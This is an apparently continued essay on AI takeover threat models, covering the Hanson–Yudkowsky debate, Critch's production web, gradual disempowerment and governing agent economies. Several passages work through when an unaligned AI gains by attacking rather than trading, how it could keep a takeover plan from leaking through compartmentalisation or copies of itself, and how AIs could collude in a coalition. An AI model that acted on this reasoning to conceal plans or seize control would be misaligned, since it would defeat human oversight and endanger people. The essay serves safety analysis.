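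But nearly all rivalry happens "within systems of peace and property", where the winners seldom do much harm to others when they spend their gains. When a carmaker loses customers to a better one, its shareholders lose money but keep their houses. Hanson added that governments have wasted a lot on technological races they believed they had to win. They overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second. So anyone who expects AI to lead to conquest has to explain how it differs from earlier technologies that didn't.

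Yudkowsky replied by comparing the payoffs for an AI that doesn't share human values and has just gained a decisive lead. It might get 10 units of what it wants by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe, so he expected it to take over. He argued that, unlike a carmaker, such an AI wouldn't need customers and could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. Hanson granted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but thought Yudkowsky still had to show that AI would create such a situation.

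The comparison assumes that the takeover is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, and that the AI gets nothing if it fails because people delete it. Attacking is then worth 1,000p, which is more than the 10 from trade whenever p is above 1%. With a tenth of its rivals' resources and no other advantage, the AI has a 9% chance of success when m is 1, so attacking is worth about 91. When m is 2, its chance is slightly under 1%, so attacking is worth 9.9 and trade is slightly better. The result also depends on how much the AI values a takeover. If it valued one at only 12, it would need more than an 83% chance of success to prefer attacking.

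Peace can last under only one of Hirshleifer's two formulas. Under the ratio formula, if neither side arms, either can win everything by committing the smallest amount, so both will arm. Under the difference formula, a small commitment brings only a small gain, so peace is stable as long as k times the value of the prize is no more than 4. If k is 0.04, two rivals will stay at peace over a prize worth 100 to each, but will arm over one worth 1,000. Hanson's examples mostly involve modest prizes that courts protect, whereas Yudkowsky was describing a far larger prize and a winner that no court could punish.

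#### Who would give the plan away

Hanson's remarks about leaks and suppliers suggest another reason for an AI to prefer trade. While an AI trades, its suppliers profit from its success. If they learned that it planned a conquest, they would expect to lose those profits and perhaps their lives, so they would have a strong reason to stop supplying it or warn others. Employees and human allies would also have a strong reason to stop helping it or warn others. Subagents might too, if the takeover would frustrate their goals.

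The risk that a plan leaks rises quickly with the number of people who know about it. If each of 100 people has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, there is about a 10% chance that somebody will. With 1,000 people, the chance is 63%. The AI could reduce this risk by telling most of its delegates only what they needed for their own tasks, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings. It could also rely on copies of itself, whose decisions wouldn't be independent. If one copy would keep the secret, the others probably would too, so a thousand copies might be hardly more likely to leak it than one. But if something about the plan made one copy turn against it, many others might do the same.

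## Whether an economy of AIs would be safer for people

If the delegation argument is right, any AI that tried to run the world would break up into thousands of agents with their own goals and budgets, so no single AI could take over. But people would still share the world with many capable AIs, and could lose control of it in at least two other ways.

The delegation argument rules out only takeover by one AI. Several AIs with different goals could still form a coalition, seize control together and divide what they took. AIs could also displace people through competition, doing more of the work and making more of the decisions because they are better or cheaper, until people have little influence left. Nobody has to plan or want this displacement, and it is roughly what we would expect if AIs had to outcompete everyone else.

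### The case for many AIs

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson advised people who feared domination by a single competitor to favour whatever narrows the gaps between competitors, such as shared standards and trade in parts. If AIs stay closely matched, each has rivals that can resist it. Change would probably also be more gradual, so people could see what an early AI did wrong and amend the law before its successors became much more powerful.

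In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied that a mind more powerful than all others could still be harmless if it didn't want to kill people or tell them what to do. By the same reasoning, a thousand evenly matched AIs aren't safe for people if none of them cares what happens to people.

Hanson puts more trust in law than in shared goals. In his post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't expect anyone to want their skills, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. He thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income", however strange the robots' values, if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people.

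Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, suggests that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours. Fast growth might make this easier by raising the return on savings. Someone who needs $20,000 a year must own $400,000 if her capital earns 5% after inflation, but only about $67,000 if it earns 30%. This would be less help to the many people who own almost nothing.

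Hanson grants that some things are scarce, such as houses with a sea view, and that richer neighbours could outbid us for them. He points out that this is a bigger problem if the neighbours want the same things we do, so AIs with odd tastes might be easier to live with. But almost any AI would want energy, and land for its computers and solar panels, and people need both.

A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, argues that good law is much less valuable than an AI that wants you to have what you enjoy. It compares trading with the world economy to having a world economy that wanted above all to please you. Hanson could accept this and still favor law, because he thinks such an AI would be much harder to get. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responded to the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AIs that we can prove will always have benign values and will pass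 them on to every system they create. Hanson expected that even attempting this would require very strict controls. He preferred enforceable contracts in which each generation pays the next to keep certain loyalties, and thought history offered many successful models.

### Whether the AIs would combine

Competing AIs protect people only if they don't join forces. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who co-wrote the early work on software that pays rent, proposed a model of AI in which they might not. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as holding that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent.

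If he is right, the AI that designs a power station and the AI that checks the design might come from different developers and have different training. The checker would gain nothing by approving a dangerous design, and its owner could reward it for finding faults. To collude, the two would need a reason to cooperate, a way to recognise each other's intentions, and confidence that no other checker would expose them, so varied AIs wouldn't necessarily conspire.

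This protection weakens if the AIs aren't varied. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that many agents may be copies of a single base model, which would reduce conflict within a group. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, mostly instances of one model, cooperated readily.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. This shows that software can collude without an explicit agreement, but it is weak evidence about takeovers. A seller can raise its price slightly and lower it the next day if its rivals don't follow, but an AI that starts an attack can't easily take it back if no others join in.

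#### Yudkowsky's synchronised takeoff

In a comment on his post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky wrote that even if many AI projects advanced at the same pace and traded with one another, they might "come to their own compromise", take off together and consume the biosphere. He thought it more likely that one project would pull ahead of the rest.

In his view, people would be left out because there is a "huge barrier" to applying an AI's improvements to a human brain. If one AI discovers a better way to plan, it can sell the method to other AIs, but people can't install it. So the sharing that Hanson recommended would keep the AIs close to one another in ability while all of them moved further ahead of us.

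Binding agreements also make it less likely that one AI will dominate, but they make a joint takeover easier. When Yudkowsky added to Hanson's list of factors, he said that competitors who can make and keep agreements to share the proceeds of risky ventures will be less unequal afterwards. Without such agreements, each AI in a joint takeover would have to worry that the others would turn on it once they had won.

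People could try to break up such a coalition by paying for information. Suppose ten AIs plan a takeover that has a 50% chance of success and would be worth 1,000 in total. If they would split the proceeds equally and get nothing for failing, each can expect 50. A reward of 60 would then be enough to tempt any of them to inform on the rest, and people would pay far more than that to keep control of the world.

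However, the informer has to believe that it will be paid. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a legal scholar, argues that people should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, because he thinks this would reduce the risk that they would attack humanity. These rights would also let an informer sue if people refused to pay the reward. But an AI that expected the takeover to succeed would have little use for a claim against the losing side. AIs that can own property can also legally buy up what people need.

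### Whether property rights would last

The LessWrong post *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* supposes that Hanson is right so far: many organisations share their ideas, growth is peaceful, and no basement project takes over. It argues that, even then, keeping a human alive becomes a less profitable use of land and energy as AIs improve. A field that feeds 50 people might instead hold solar panels for computers that earn a thousand times as much.

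People who owned the field could refuse to sell it, but the post argues that property rights tend to fail when someone else could use the property much more efficiently. Farmers didn't buy their land from the nomads who had lived on it, and English landowners took over common land that villagers had used for generations. Moving our minds onto computers and living on rent might not save us either, since an emulated human brain could still be very wasteful compared with an AI designed for efficiency.

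The English example raises another problem for Hanson. Parliament, where landowners had most of the power, approved many of the enclosures, and the law often gave villagers little or nothing for what they lost. So people who have no say in the law can lose their property without any breakdown of law.

#### The slippery slope

According to the post, Hanson's answer is that AIs would be afraid to rob people because that could start them robbing one another. Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. Taking everything from people would make the AIs about 1% richer. If it might also start a war that would destroy a fifth of their wealth, the AIs would gain on average only if the chance of war were below about 5%.

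But if people still owned 30%, seizing it would add 30 to the AIs' 70, and they would lose about 14 in the war, so they would gain even if war were certain. AIs would therefore be most tempted to seize people's property when they have become strong enough to win but people still own a lot. The temptation shrinks as the AIs get richer by other means. This partly supports Hanson, provided that people get through the dangerous period and their last 1% doesn't include something the AIs badly want.

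The post replies that the chance of war might be tiny. AIs can share improvements with one another and get most of what they would gain from robbery. They can't do this with people, so they could agree to rob only humans and would have no reason to rob one another as well. English landowners, for example, took the commons without going on to seize one another's estates.

Which owners' claims AIs respect may depend on how they enforce their own agreements. If they rely on the same courts and land registries as people do, canceling one group's claims would be risky, because any AI might fear belonging to the next group. If they can check one another's source code, they may not need those courts. Hanson's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that robots use the same law with people as among themselves, which is less likely to hold the better AIs are at making private agreements.

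### Displacement that nobody plans

So far the danger has come from AIs that decide to take something. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people might lose everything without any such decision. His main story goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind.
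2. The most automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and soon they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this a "production web".
3. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and governments can no longer follow the money.
4. Customers get excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators who look for harm to consumers can't find any.
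5. By the time people realise that the firms aren't serving their interests, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them.
6. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand better reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated firms, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and the rest keep going if one wanders off, so the group's arrival doesn't depend on any particular member. Competitive pressure has a similar effect in the production web, because if one firm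 refuses to automate, another takes its customers.

These firms have owners, and if each firm's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it isn't clear why it would destroy the air they breathe. Critch answers this objection partly by saying that the AIs wouldn't quite do what the shareholders wanted, because their real objectives would be whatever training had produced. His story is therefore partly about AIs with the wrong goals, and better training might prevent the outcome he describes.

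Competition can cause harm even if every AI obeys its owner. Suppose there are 100 firms, each with one owner, and each firm can earn 10 more by handing all its decisions to AI. Each firm that does so also creates costs of 20, split equally among the 100 owners, perhaps because pollution rises or the law gets harder to enforce. An owner who makes the change gains 10 and bears 0.2 of the costs it creates, so she is 9.8 better off whatever the others do. But if all 100 owners make the change, each gains 10 and bears costs of 20, leaving everyone 10 worse off than if none had.

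Governments have solved many problems of this kind, such as acid rain, by making everyone follow the same rule. Critch's version with competing countries suggests why they might fail here. Still, if Rohin Shah was right that inefficient countries can survive, a country might keep stricter rules and accept being poorer than its neighbours as long as they left it in peace.

#### Why institutions have served people

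In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they couldn't function without us. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms therefore have to please people to sell to them, and people have money to spend because firms need their work. If AIs did the work, most of the money now paid in wages would go elsewhere.

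States have needed people too. They tax workers, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. The comparison is suggestive, though Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Unlike an oil state, a state with AI weapons might not need human soldiers either.

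Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state rather than solve it. Citizens would lose the power they had as taxpayers, and the government would gain power over them because they would depend on it for income. AI companies would also have the money to lobby for lower taxes and to influence what voters believe.

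"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people and AI-run firms that no person controls each hold half of all wealth. The firms reinvest all their returns and grow by 30% a year, while people spend some of theirs and their wealth grows by 10%. After 20 years people are nearly seven times richer but own only about 3% of the total. If the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, their money will buy about a fifteenth as much land as before, so they could have plenty of entertainment and medicine and still be unable to afford a farm.

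Hanson partly answers this in his posts on savings. People who already owned land, or shares in the firms, wouldn't need wages and wouldn't have to buy at the new prices. But ownership protects their consumption more than their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, so the example fits Hanson's view of property as well as Millidge's view of power. However, the aristocrats lived under a state that still needed people, and AI might remove that protection.

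Hanson is closer to his critics on culture. Ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out with those people, which has limited their harm. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would disappear if AIs could spread ideas without humans. They also cite Hanson's own warning that, even without AI, weaker selection against such ideas could let cultures drift in ways that catastrophically harm human welfare.

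This forecast is based on incentives, and nobody has seen an economy that could do without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They add that it could happen even if every AI carried out its instructions correctly, so teaching each AI to obey wouldn't be enough.

### Governing a population of agents

Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that many agents may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single powerful AI. A regulator can record what agents buy from and say to one another, slow their dealings, and stop them in an emergency, even if it can't tell what one AI is thinking. Agents would trade in a market with guarded connections to the outside world. Each would have an identity it couldn't forge, linked to a legal owner responsible for what it did.

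Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work, and would lose it if they caused harm through malice or negligence. If an agent could gain 100 by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, a bond of more than 200 would deter it. Bonds could work well against fraud, but they wouldn't deter a takeover, because a successful coalition would control whoever held them.

Several dangers that Tomašev and colleagues list show that having many agents gives little protection by itself. Careful agents may cost more to run, so careless ones could drive them out of the market unless customers pay extra for safety. One group of agents could outcompete the rest and use its wealth to resist correction. A network of limited agents could also start acting as a single general intelligence, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "patchwork AGI", without anyone noticing. They recommend watching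 for small groups of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information and may be becoming the core of such a system.

Enforcing these rules would require a central authority, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people or the AIs might capture it. Keeping the agents apart may also be harder than it sounds, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face incident. A separate market also has to be built deliberately. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the default as an economy of agents that emerges on its own and is fully open to the human one.

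### What heavy delegation would change

The effect of delegation on each outcome depends on whether the AI at the top keeps control of its subagents:

| Outcome | If the AI keeps control of its subagents | If the subagents own resources and can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one AI | No less likely | Less likely |
| Takeover by a coalition | Little change | Could go either way |
| Displacement through competition | Little change | Probably more likely |

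Takeover by one AI becomes less likely only if delegation creates agents that can refuse to take part or warn its opponents.

The same independence can make a coalition against people either harder or easier to form. A plan that needs the consent of a thousand agents is harder to agree on and easier to betray than one that needs ten. But each independent agent is a possible member, and a coalition may not need them all. If 50 of the thousand would be enough, the other 950 protect people only if they find out in time and would rather help people than join the coalition.

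Independent agents would make displacement more likely because each would compete with people for customers, land and energy. If an AI that firmly controlled its subagents cared about people, it could leave them some of these resources without being outcompeted by its own subagents. A thousand independent AIs might all prefer to leave people enough land and still outbid them for it, because any AI that held back would be at a disadvantage to the rest.

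People can also cause their own displacement by delegating too much. Critch's story begins with human managers handing their work to software because it does the job better. A government that watched only for one AI pulling ahead could miss this, since the leading AIs might stay evenly matched while people's share of income fell towards zero.
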